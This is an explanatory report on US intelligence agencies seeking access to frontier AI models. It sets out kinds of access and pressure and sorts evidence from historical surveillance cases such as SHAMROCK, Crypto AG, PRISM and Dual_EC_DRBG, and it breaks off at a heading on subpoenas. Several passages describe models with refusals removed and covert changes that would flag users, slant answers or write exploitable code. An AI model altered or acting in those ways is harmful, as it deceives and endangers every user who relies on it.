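# Government pressure on frontier AI developers to give intelligence agencies access: what is documented and what is speculation

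## Who is involved and what "access" can mean

Intelligence agencies want to use the most capable AI models, and private companies own most of them. A government can ask a company for access, buy it, require it by law, or punish the company for refusing. How far governments have gone is disputed, especially in the United States, where most of the leading companies and most of the public evidence are found. Official texts and on-the-record statements settle some points. Others rest on what unnamed officials have told reporters, and some claims have no direct evidence.

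In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which directs defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff "without delay". In December the National Security Agency, responding to reports that it was holding research back, said it was "collaborating with the labs" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). "Available" and "collaborating" can mean anything from an ordinary software subscription to a copy of the model itself.

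### The companies and the agencies

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models. Three appear repeatedly in the American record: OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Google, which makes Gemini; and Anthropic, which makes Claude and Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

Such a company's most valuable asset is its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own machines and alter it by further training, without the developer's help or knowledge. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models to themselves. Customers normally send text to a server that the company controls and get text back. Other developers publish their weights. *NSA Deputy Director Tim Kosiba Details Agency's Push for Access* (Bennet, 2026) explains that anyone can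 download and alter these open-weight models.

The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes and collects signals intelligence by intercepting foreign communications and other electronic signals. NSA's *Mission & Combat Support* also lists cybersecurity and support for "computer network operations", a term that includes breaking into other countries' systems. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

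The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gathers intelligence abroad, much of it from human sources. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates federal crimes and looks for foreign spies inside the United States, so it is the agency most likely to serve a developer with a warrant. NSPM-11 is addressed to the directors of both, and Government Executive (2026) lists the FBI among the agencies that are to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies.

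The public record on the CIA and FBI is thinner than on the NSA. DefenseScoop's *Transparency is key as AI gets smarter, experts say* (2025) covered a panel on trust in advanced AI that included Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's chief AI officer. According to the trade association INSA (2026), speakers at an August 2026 conference described the CIA's efforts to cut its purchasing time to about six months. The FBI's best-known AI project is Countershift, a defensive programme. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) reported that it is meant to protect critical infrastructure.

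### Why the agencies want the models

The most pressing reason for agencies to want access is that a model that finds software flaws quickly can help them repair their own networks and break into other people's. In April 2026 Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, predicted a period in which "offense is uniquely advantaged", as Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, later said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours (Defense One, 2026). Warner's secondhand account gives no detail of the test, but it does suggest why the NSA would want such a model.

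The other reason is that the NSA collects far more material than its analysts can review, from intercepted conversations to the emissions of radars and weapons. David Imbordino, head of the agency's cybersecurity directorate, said in September 2026 that AI could let analysts "triage so much more" and do work that now takes days or weeks in much less time, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Language models can also translate, which is useful because most of the agency's targets do not speak English.

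Agencies cannot meet these needs by building equally good models themselves. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a government "unable to outbuild the frontier" that works on its relations with the companies instead. NSPM-11 suggests much the same by ordering faster purchasing to close the "capability gap" between the public and the national security workforce.

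### Five kinds of access

*User data* means what people type into a model or upload to it, plus account details and logs. An agency that obtains it learns about the users but gains no AI capability, as when it demands someone's e-mail. The developer has to retrieve the records, so it knows about the demand and may be able to contest it, but it cannot see what the agency does with the records after handing them over. The harm falls on the user, who may have told a chatbot things they have told nobody else and may never learn of the disclosure.

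*Use of a released model* is the access any paying customer has. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models reached federal customers in August 2026, a month after their public release, through a service with government security authorisation, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log requests, enforce its rules and cut the customer off, but it may see very little when the model runs inside a classified government network. The main danger is that a model can expand surveillance that the law permits but that a shortage of analysts had kept small.

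A developer can cut off a customer, even when it does not want to. In June 2026, Anthropic pulled back its most advanced models after the administration imposed export controls on the company, and parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result. To remove that weakness, NSPM-11 instructs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade a system on which their personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency with those terms would still be a customer for a released model, but the developer would lose most of its power to stop the agency from using it.

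*Early use of an unreleased model* gives an agency a capability that its adversaries and most people who defend ordinary networks do not yet have. The agency can test the model for dangerous skills. It can also use the model to find software flaws, and must then choose between reporting them for repair and keeping them for its own break-ins. If the developer hosts the model, it can monitor the testing and withdraw access. However, the developer may lose some control over the release date once an official has seen something alarming.

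Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a borderline case in this category. The company offered it to only about 40 organisations, which makes it closer to unreleased than to released, because those organisations have the same head start over everyone else that access to an unreleased model would give them. The Decoder reported that the NSA was among the users, citing an Axios report with two unnamed sources. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks, did not have the model in April 2026.

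*A model with fewer restrictions* can mean one that refuses fewer requests or one that the agency is allowed to use for more purposes. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and their terms of use forbid some purposes regardless of what the model would do. An agency may want a version that writes working attack code without refusing, a contract that drops the forbidden purposes, or both. The developer knows which restrictions it removed but may know little about what happens afterwards. The agency's own staff could misuse the model, or someone could steal it, and a stolen copy without refusals would help a criminal as readily as an analyst.

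The deepest kind of access is *the weights, or a hidden change to the model*. An agency with the weights can run the model on an isolated network, train the refusals out of it and copy it, all without the developer's help. The developer can neither see this nor switch the model off. A foreign intelligence service could also steal the weights from the agency. A hidden change can be made to the model the public uses without any file leaving the company. The altered model might flag certain users, slant certain answers, or write code with a weakness that the agency knows how to exploit. The harm reaches every user, and none of them could easily detect it. The developer would know about the change if it had made it itself, but might not if an intelligence agent on its staff had.

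Most of these distinctions disappear with an open-weight model, because any agency, American or foreign, can download it, run it privately and remove its refusals without anyone's permission.

### Four kinds of pressure

The kinds of pressure differ in what happens to a company that refuses. A *request* carries no stated consequence, and the company can decline and keep its contracts and licences. In a *bargain over a contract*, a company that rejects the government's terms loses the deal. A *legal order* makes refusal unlawful, though the company can challenge the order in court, sometimes under a gag order that bans it from telling anyone about the demand. A *penalty for refusing* takes away something beyond the deal under discussion.

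Bargaining can be hard to distinguish from a penalty, as in NSPM-11. Its section on security partnerships refers to "willing" companies, which suggests a request. Another section directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct has repeatedly been inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. Dropping an unsatisfactory supplier is still bargaining, but the section also covers work that such a company does as a subcontractor to other firms. Interfering in business between third parties looks much more like a penalty.

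Any kind of access can in principle go with any kind of pressure. The grid describes what each combination would look like, whether or not it has ever occurred.

| | Request | Bargain over a contract | Legal order | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User data** | An official asks for a user's records informally | A contract gives the agency reports on how people use a model | A warrant or surveillance order compels disclosure | A company loses other business after withholding records |
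| **Released model** | An agency asks to become a customer | The two sides negotiate price, hosting and terms | A statute compels the company to supply the state | The state excludes a company that will not sell |
| **Unreleased model** | Officials invite the company to submit a model before launch | A purchase includes early versions | A licensing law requires submission | Officials block or delay the launch of a model that the company withheld |
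| **Fewer restrictions** | An agency asks for a version that refuses less | The contract drops the developer's usage rules | A court orders technical help that removes a safeguard | The state blacklists a company that keeps its rules |
| **Weights or hidden change** | An agency asks for a copy, or for a quiet alteration | The company sells a copy for a classified network | An order compels delivery or alteration, with a gag | The state threatens the company's other business until it complies |

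A single dispute can move across the grid, for instance when an agency's request fails and its parent department turns to penalties.

### "Access to all the models"

On 27 August 2026 Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, joined officials from three other intelligence agencies on a panel in Bethesda, Maryland. "We want access to all the models," he said, adding that the agency would "take advantage of that". He spoke of "a lot of conversations" in industry, especially among the frontier companies, and said that people would always have to check that the agency's use of the models complied with the law. The quotations come from Defense One. Bennet's article the next day draws on the trade publication Nextgov/FCW, so it doesn't independently confirm them. INSA, which co-organised the event, confirms that Kosiba was on the panel, but its short summary doesn't include his remark about access.

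Kosiba did not name the companies, say which models the NSA uses, or disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased system. Neither article makes clear whether anyone asked him, so his silence cannot be read as a refusal to answer, let alone as a hint that a developer had provided such a system.

The plainest reading of his words is that they refer to the use of released models. Defense One lists three arrangements that "access" might cover: a service that the company runs, a version inside a government environment, or access for testing the security of classified networks. The second comes closest to giving the agency possession of the weights, because they would be stored on machines that the state controls or supervises. Whether the agency could copy or alter them would depend on the contract and on who administers the machines.

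Kosiba could also have meant early use of unreleased models, since the NSA's director decides which models fall under the testing arrangement in Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026. But he did not say that the arrangement was running. In December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He named no source for that claim, and it does not establish what Kosiba meant in August.

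Nothing in the remark suggests that the agency wants models with fewer restrictions, the weights of closed models or hidden changes. The remark is about wanting models, not user data. It also doesn't establish that the agency pressured anyone. An official who says publicly what his agency wants is at most making a request, and "conversations" could mean anything from a sales call to an ultimatum.

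### Cooperation and pressure

Companies have their own reasons to work with the NSA. In September 2024 Kristina Walter, who ran the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with "big frontier companies" to counter foreign hackers. According to NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the same centre now houses a unit that works with industry to protect advanced AI from theft and attack. NSA's *News & Highlights* records a joint warning with the FBI and CISA in September 2026 that Chinese companies were training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. A developer that fears foreign spies benefits from this cooperation, so even close contact with the NSA is weak evidence that the developer was forced into it.

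Cooperation can also continue during a dispute. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report, from anonymous sources, that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the NSA. By then, the agency's parent department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not relax some of its safeguards. This designation is a formal finding that excludes a supplier from defence work on security grounds. It is evidence that the government applied pressure, but not that Anthropic gave way, and the company sued.

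The research pause of late 2026 is harder to interpret. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help break encryption, and that the administration asked them to pause. He said it was unclear whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three had paused at the NSA's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds, which suggests that OpenAI agreed with the request at least as much as it gave in to pressure.

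The NSA replied on 8 December that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) covered both the statement and the reports it appeared to answer. The denial was narrow, because the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, as DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*. The public evidence therefore supports only that a request was reported. No penalty for refusing is known, and it is uncertain how far the companies complied.

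A pause in research is not a form of access, but Reuters' sources said the NSA was also considering requiring a "first look" at significant code-breaking results. That would give the agency knowledge produced by a model, without the model itself, its weights or any user's data. The grid has no row for this kind of access.

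## What counts as documented, and how earlier secret arrangements came to light

Much of the evidence about intelligence agencies and technology companies resembles the evidence for the cryptography pause, which consists of claims from unnamed sources and a narrow denial. A few labels help to sort this evidence, and older cases, some of them now well understood, show how far to trust the evidence under each label.

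### Four labels and their traps

A claim is *documented* if it rests on an official text, a court finding or filed record, an authenticated leaked document, or a party's on-the-record statement about its own conduct. A *reported* claim comes from an established news outlet that relies on unnamed sources, and nobody has confirmed it on the record. An *inferred* claim has no direct evidence and is argued from motive, opportunity or precedent. Inferred claims are speculation, though they sometimes turn out to be right. A claim is *refuted* when the evidence against it is better than any evidence that supported it.

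Each label applies to a single claim, so claims about the same affair can have different labels. It is documented that the NSA collected messages from internet companies under a programme called PRISM, but the claim that PRISM let the agency access the companies' servers at will is refuted.

Anyone can file a court complaint, and the filing proves only that the plaintiff made the accusation. A sworn declaration is stronger evidence because the witness risks prosecution for lying. But a disputed fact isn't settled until a judge or jury makes a finding, and many national security cases end before that happens.

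Denials also need close reading. In June 2013 Google's chief executive, Larry Page, wrote that the company had not joined any programme that gave the government "direct access" to its servers. That was accurate and compatible with Google handing over users' messages when it received a legal order. A sincere denial can also be wrong, because the person making it may not know about the arrangement. In a telegram programme of the 1940s, only two or three people in each participating company knew about it.

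Several news stories can also rest on a single source. The Washington Post and The Guardian published their PRISM stories on the same evening, from the same leaked slides, and both described direct access to servers. Their agreement added almost no evidence for that claim, since neither newspaper had a separate way of checking what the slides meant.

### Telegrams: Project SHAMROCK

From August 1945 to May 1975, a programme code-named SHAMROCK gave the NSA and its military predecessors copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975–76 into the intelligence agencies, called it probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans. RCA Global and ITT World Communications handed over nearly all their international traffic, and Western Union International handed over a narrower selection. In the programme's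 last two or three years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

During the Second World War, censorship law had given the military access to all such messages. In August 1945, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the companies to let part of that access continue. An ITT official flatly refused. Western Union agreed, unless the attorney general ruled the practice illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be "the only non-co-operative company". ITT's president gave in, on condition that the attorney general found the programme lawful. The companies' lawyers all advised against taking part. The committee found no record that the attorney general gave the assurance at the time, but the copying started within weeks.

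The companies still worried about prosecution. In December 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal, who said he was speaking for President Truman, promised ITT and RCA that they would not be prosecuted, but warned that he could not bind his successors. The next year his office tried to get Congress to change the communications law that the arrangement appeared to break, but the attempt failed, partly because the Defense Department did not want a debate on the Senate floor. In 1949 the companies got a new promise from Forrestal's successor. Both sides told the Senate that no money or favours had changed hands.

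At first the agency's staff sorted paper tapes of the telegrams by hand for foreign targets. RCA and ITT switched to magnetic tape in the 1960s, which let computers pick out messages by name, including the names of Americans on a "watch list" that covered anti-war and civil rights activists. Nobody told the companies about this change. The Church Committee said in its public statement of November 1975 that there was no evidence that any of them had asked what the government was doing with the material.

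The programme came to light through CIA records. In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, L. Britt Snider, a lawyer on the committee's staff, recalls spending weeks trying to get information from the NSA without success. By his account, the breakthrough was the CIA's compilation of its own past abuses, about 800 pages long, which mentioned a New York office that the CIA had provided so that the NSA could copy telegrams. The NSA still gave him no proper answer until The New York Times published part of the story in August 1975.

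Even then the official account was incomplete. The statement that the committee's chairman read out in November dated the peacetime arrangement to 1947 and omitted ITT's refusal. The companies said they could find no records. In March 1976 the Defense Department told the committee that a lower-level NSA employee had produced a file, which revealed the 1945 visits and the pressure on ITT. More documents turned up in the National Archives a month later. Snider found the timing "highly suspicious". For about four months, a Senate statement based on sworn testimony had the wrong starting date and made the companies look more willing than they had been.

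### Rigged cipher machines: Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting secret messages. More than 120 countries bought its equipment, according to the German broadcaster DW. From 1970, the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, owned the company and secretly had its machines built so that the two agencies could spy on its customers by breaking their codes.

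The relationship had started two decades before the purchase. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two researchers who helped investigate and expose the affair, describes how American codebreakers feared losing access to other countries' messages when the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, brought out a stronger machine. In 1950 William Friedman, then the leading American codebreaker, proposed paying Hagelin $700,000 to sell secure machines only to approved buyers. Officials rejected the deal because they did not trust Hagelin, but he acted as if they had accepted it, and an unwritten agreement took shape during the 1950s.

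The US Army also held large stocks of an older Hagelin machine, which ruined his sales whenever they reached the market. Crypto Museum says the Americans used this surplus as a threat to keep control over him. Even so, in 1957 he secretly sold his new machines to countries on the forbidden list. The CIA and the BND bought the company in June 1970, with half the shares each, so they no longer had to bargain with it. The CIA became sole owner in 1994.

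Outsiders suspected the company long before they could prove anything. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, who had not known that his machines were rigged. *US and Germany secretly owned Swiss cryptography company* (De Maesschalck, 2020), citing The Washington Post, reports that the CIA complained in its own history of the operation of a "storm of publicity" after the arrest. The Swiss federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995 but gave up without finding out who owned the firm. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that the suspicions were correct, but a reader in those years could reasonably have concluded that an official investigation had looked into them and found nothing.

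Proof came in February 2020, when The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television published material from internal CIA and BND histories. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, pointed out that specialists already knew about the rigging and that the documents were what was new. Because all the outlets had worked from the same papers, the best confirmation came from a Swiss parliamentary committee. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the committee obtained the CIA history through Switzerland's intelligence service and established that it was authentic, although it contained small mistakes about Switzerland. The company had already been liquidated in 2018, according to Swissinfo.

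### A locked room in San Francisco

In January 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought company documents to the office of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and said he could prove that the NSA was tapping the internet. He had worked in the company's building on Folsom Street, where fibre-optic cables carried traffic for AT&T and other networks. He had found that a splitter was sending a copy of the light signal down to a locked room, Room 641A.

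Boing Boing's *How a retired technician handed EFF the proof of NSA mass spying* (2026) states as fact that hardware in the room gave the NSA a copy of every byte passing through. Klein's evidence does not fully establish this. The *Declaration of Mark Klein in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, which he swore for the EFF's lawsuit against AT&T, covers what he saw and read at work. He could testify to the splitter and the wiring, but he had not operated the equipment behind the door. An expert witness, formerly an adviser to the US communications regulator, gave evidence of what the room could do, judging that equipment "well suited" to capturing and analysing large volumes of data, according to EFF's *Intercepting Communications at AT&T Folsom Street Facility*.

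According to the introduction to Klein's published statement, AT&T asked the judge to keep the documents out of court and order the EFF to return them. The request unintentionally strengthened the case that the documents were genuine, because a company has little reason to demand the return of forgeries.

No court decided what the room was for. Congress gave the telephone companies retroactive immunity in 2008, which ended the case against AT&T. In a related suit against the NSA, a federal judge held in 2015 that Klein could not establish the room's purpose from his own knowledge. Stronger confirmation came that August, when The New York Times and ProPublica published documents from Edward Snowden, the contractor who had leaked NSA files two years earlier. Klein discussed them in the Democracy Now! interview *Meet the Whistleblower Who Exposed the Secret Room*. The files used a code name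 for the NSA's closest corporate partner, and the reporters identified it as AT&T partly by matching the repair date of an undersea cable. The files also showed that the NSA spent $188.9 million on the partnership in 2011.

The access was therefore to user data on a very large scale, and money was involved, at least in later years. As for pressure, a Senate committee disclosed in 2007 that companies helping with the warrantless surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 had received letters stating that the president had authorised it. Nearly all the letters added that the attorney general considered it lawful. The telegraph companies had asked for similar assurances in 1947. Wikipedia's *Room 641A* dates the start of the room's operations to 2003, and the room stayed secret until 2006.

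### PRISM

The slides Snowden leaked, published in June 2013, listed nine internet companies from which the NSA collected messages and files. Collection began with Microsoft in September 2007, followed by Yahoo, Google, Facebook and others, and extended to Apple in October 2012. The programme had stayed secret for almost six years.

Within days, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, confirmed that PRISM existed. His statement described it as an internal computer system for handling data that companies supplied under Section 702, a law that allows the government to order American firms to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. That confirmation and the slides make PRISM one of the best documented cases. The government obtained user data, and it pressured companies through legal orders that they had to keep secret. It also reimbursed companies for some of their costs,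 which is different from paying them for voluntary help.

PRISM is also unusual because the main secrets were its scale and its list of participants. Congress had publicly debated and passed the law behind it in 2008. Some people had inferred from its text that large e-mail providers received orders, but the slides supplied the names and dates.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the RSA contract

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an eavesdropper who can predict them can reconstruct the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four methods of generating them. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a slow method that the NSA had written and promoted. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that it could contain a backdoor.

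The standard fixes two points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, whose points can be "multiplied" by whole numbers. This multiplication is easy to do, but recovering the multiplier from the result is practically impossible. The generator holds a secret number *s*. At each step it computes *s*Q and outputs most of the digits of its horizontal coordinate. It also computes *s*P, whose horizontal coordinate becomes the next secret number.

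Someone who knows a number *e* for which P = *e*Q can take one output, try the 65,536 possibilities for its 16 missing bits, and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying that point by *e* gives *e*(*s*Q) = *s*(*e*Q) = *s*P, which is where the next secret number comes from. That person can then predict every later output. An outsider given only P and Q cannot find *e*, but whoever chose the two points could have picked *e* first and kept it.

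The mathematics proves that such a key could exist, but not that anyone has it. In September 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos from the Snowden files appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness, and NIST then told people to stop using the generator. Michael Wertheimer, the NSA's former research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop its support after 2007 had been regrettable, but he did not admit to a backdoor. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, writes without qualification that the NSA inserted one. That is very probably right, but the claim that the agency has *e* is still an inference, though much better supported than most.

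In December 2013 Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the contract, that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made the weak standard Dual_EC_DRBG the default random number generator in a widely used software kit. RSA's use of the generator as a default from 2004 is documented because the company acknowledged it. The sum and its purpose have been reported but not documented.

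RSA's response shows how a denial can sound broader than it is. The company said it had never entered into a contract "with the intention of weakening" its products, and it rejected the allegation of a secret contract to include a *known* flawed generator. Neither statement rules out a payment for making the generator the default when RSA believed it was sound. By Reuters' account, the NSA may well have misled people at RSA too.

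### Yahoo's mail scanning

Reuters, citing former employees and another person who knew of the events, reported in October 2016 that Yahoo had built software the previous year to search all incoming e-mail for something specified by American intelligence. The sources said the chief executive had complied with a classified order without telling the company's own security team. The team found the software and at first thought it was the work of hackers. The head of security left soon afterwards.

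Yahoo called the article misleading and said that the scanning it described "does not exist on our systems", a present-tense denial that did not rule out scanning in 2015. The New York Times then reported, citing its own unnamed officials, that Yahoo had acted under a secret court order and used a modified version of an existing filter for spam and child abuse images to search for a digital signature used by a terrorist group. Its account differed from Reuters' on how the system worked, but both said that Yahoo had scanned incoming mail under legal compulsion. The two outlets apparently had separate sources, which makes their agreement stronger evidence than reports by two newspapers relying on the same set of slides.

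The company later published a letter asking the government to confirm whether the order existed and, if so, to declassify it. No confirmation followed, so the scanning is still only reported, though it is widely believed to have taken place. The scanning had stayed secret for about 18 months. The alleged order went further than a normal demand for records because it made the company alter its own system to search everybody's mail.

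### Claims that failed or weakened

The claim that PRISM gave "direct access" came from a leaked slide that contained the words "directly from the servers". The first version of The Washington Post's story said the NSA and FBI were tapping into the companies' central servers, but the Post revised it within about a day. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body with access to classified material, reported that the government sends a company an identifier, such as an e-mail address, and the company must hand over the matching communications. The slides were genuine, but they were a short briefing for colleagues who already knew the system, and outsiders read a loose phrase as a technical description.

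Bloomberg Businessweek's "The Big Hack", published in October 2018, cited 17 unnamed sources and no document that anyone could examine. It claimed that Chinese military operatives had tiny spy chips added to server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. It also claimed that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple, and that Amazon had discovered the chips while vetting a firm it was thinking of buying. Factory managers were allegedly pressured with bribes and threats of inspections that could close their plants.

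Apple's denial was much harder to find loopholes in than RSA's or Yahoo's. The company said that it had never found malicious chips in any server and that no gag order prevented it from saying more. Amazon was equally specific, and American and British security officials said they had no reason to doubt either company. An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested samples of its boards and found nothing, though the tests are weaker evidence than an independent examination would be because Supermicro paid for them.

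The bigger problem is that in eight years nobody has publicly produced an altered board of the kind the article described. Unlike a secret contract, which can be locked in a safe, rigged hardware sits in customers' racks, where any of them can take it apart. Bloomberg has not retracted the story, and it published a longer one along similar lines in 2021, but by ordinary standards of evidence the chip claim is close to refuted.

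The suspicion about NIST's elliptic curves lasted much longer. NIST published these curves in 2000, and they underlie a widely used method of digital signature. Each one comes from a "seed", a string of digits that a scrambling function turns into part of the curve's equation. This procedure was meant to be reassuring, because nobody can choose a convenient curve and work backwards to its seed. But Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. If the agency knew of a secret weakness affecting one curve in a trillion, it could have tried trillions of seeds and handed over one that produced a weak curve.

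*A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, by Koblitz and Menezes, recounts that in the early 1990s supporters of the rival RSA method claimed an earlier NSA signature scheme contained a backdoor. Those supporters had a commercial reason to say so. The discovery about Dual_EC_DRBG made the later worry about the curves look far more reasonable, because both cases involved the same agency, the same standards body and unexplained constants.

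In October 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its Claude models had traced the seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the time on a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the published seeds with his own program. For P-256, the best-known of the curves, the starting time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the program reached the published seed on its 1,842nd attempt.

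The result matters because it limits how much choice the NSA had. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) supposes that the agency could pick any second in 1997 or 1998, about 2^26 possibilities, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves (2^4). That makes 2^30 options, or roughly a billion. The most worrying technique critics had described needed about 2^70. A weakness common enough to find within a billion attempts is still conceivable, but it would have had to escape more than 25 years of study by outside mathematicians.

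The generator produced about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and neither Anthropic nor Valsorda has found a convincing reason for the omissions. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) adds that most of the curves' starting points, another part of the standard, are still unexplained. These gaps do little to revive the old suspicion. Anthropic's own dealings with the government do not matter here, since anyone can run the program and compare the digits.

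The episode also shows how unreliable memory can be, even when the person has no reason to lie. The accepted story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the seeds from a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and people spent years trying to guess the exact words. A participant's recollection of his own work counts as documentation, but this one didn't match the digits.

### Qwest: an unresolved claim of punishment

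Joseph Nacchio ran Qwest, a large American telephone company, until 2002. In 2007 a jury convicted him of insider trading for selling shares when he knew the company was likely to miss its financial targets. Part of his defence was that he had expected secret government contracts to improve the results. In court papers unsealed that October, with many passages blacked out, he claimed that the NSA had asked for Qwest's help at a meeting in February 2001, that he had refused because he thought the request was illegal, and that the agency had then withheld work it had led him to expect.

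The evidence that Qwest refused to give the NSA customers' calling records is stronger than the evidence that the government punished it for refusing. Outside the trial, USA Today reported the refusal in 2006, citing unnamed sources, and Nacchio's lawyer said on the record that his client had turned down requests after September 2001. The claim of punishment comes from Nacchio alone, and he had a strong interest in making it. The jury never heard the classified evidence, and no court has decided whether the claim is true.

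The order of events does not prove that Qwest lost the work as a penalty. It could have lost the work because a competitor offered a better price or because its own finances were already deteriorating. But such a penalty would leave little trace, because an agency need only choose another company. The NSA's purchasing files from 2001 might show what happened. Until someone releases them, the claim remains unrefuted but little better than an inference, even though it appears in a court filing.

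### How the secrets came out, and what is missing

| Claim | Access | Pressure or payment | Time secret | What exposed or tested it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SHAMROCK** | Users' telegrams | Request, pressure on the company that refused, promises of no prosecution; no known payment | 30 years | A CIA file, then a Senate inquiry | Documented |
| **Crypto AG** | Hidden weakness in cipher machines | Informal deal with threats, then purchase of the company | Nearly 50 years from the purchase | Leaked CIA and BND histories | Documented |
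| **Room 641A** | Copies of internet traffic | Legal assurances; later payments | About 3 years | A technician with company papers | Splitter documented; NSA's use of the room strongly supported |
| **PRISM** | Users' messages and files | Legal orders; some costs repaid | Just under 6 years | Snowden's slides | Documented |
| **Dual_EC_DRBG** | Hidden weakness in a standard | The NSA wrote and promoted it | About 7 years; 1 year to first suspicion | Cryptographers, then leaked memos | NSA's role documented; its possession of the key inferred |
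| **RSA contract** | Weak generator as the default | $10 million | About 9 years | Two unnamed sources | Reported |
| **Yahoo scanning** | Search of all incoming mail | Secret legal order | About 18 months | Former employees | Reported |
| **PRISM "direct access"** | Free use of company servers | None specified | Not applicable | Oversight board's description | Refuted |
| **Supermicro chips** | Hidden change to hardware, by China | Bribes and threats | Not applicable | No altered board produced | Close to refuted |
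| **NIST curve seeds** | Hidden weakness in a standard | The NSA supplied the seeds | Origin unknown for 26 years | Reconstruction of the seeds | Inferred, now much less plausible |
| **Qwest** | Customers' calling records, refused | Loss of contracts | About 5 to 6 years | Press report and court papers | Refusal supported; punishment unresolved |

Neither the company nor the agency was the first to disclose the arrangement in any of the confirmed cases. The information came out through a technician, a contractor, former employees, leaked histories, or an investigator reading another agency's files. Only the investigator worked for an official body set up to look for such arrangements, and luck helped him find one.

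The table does not show that secrets now come out faster, because it can include only arrangements that have already come to light. The arrangements of 1945 and 1970 stayed secret for 30 and 50 years, and everything since 2000 came out in less than a decade. But an arrangement that began in 2003 and stays hidden for 50 years will not appear in any list until 2053. Recent arrangements can be in the table only if they leaked quickly, so modern secrets would look short-lived even if nothing had changed.

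Every other count also omits arrangements that nobody exposed, which probably differ from the exposed ones. Room 641A needed cables and a technician to maintain them, and PRISM needed slides to train analysts, but an understanding between one executive and one official requires no equipment or training material. According to the Church Committee, SHAMROCK's companies decided at the outset not to keep any documents. Swiss intelligence destroyed correspondence with foreign services between 2011 and 2014 that its own rules required it to keep.

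Readers also can't use the table to estimate how often suspicions prove correct. Its cases are famous, and for each there may be many false rumours that nobody found interesting enough to refute. Each new claim, including any about AI companies, needs its own evidence.

At least one official inquiry has found signs that much remains undisclosed. While investigating Crypto AG, the Swiss committee found handwritten notes about a second Swiss manufacturer that had sold insecure equipment to the federal government. Swiss television later identified it as Omnisec. The committee also described a 2007 fact sheet stating that many makers of encryption devices had built in weaknesses for some of their customers, at the prompting of American intelligence and its allies. The published summary does not list those manufacturers.

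## Legal orders for user data and technical help

The telegraph companies of 1945 could refuse the Army's request, and one briefly did. The internet companies in PRISM received legal orders, which they could not refuse. The US government can use several kinds of order, most of which Congress designed for obtaining people's messages and records. These orders apply fairly well to a chatbot's conversation logs but poorly to the model itself, although some cases outside AI show how far prosecutors have tried to extend such orders.

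### Subpoenas and warrants

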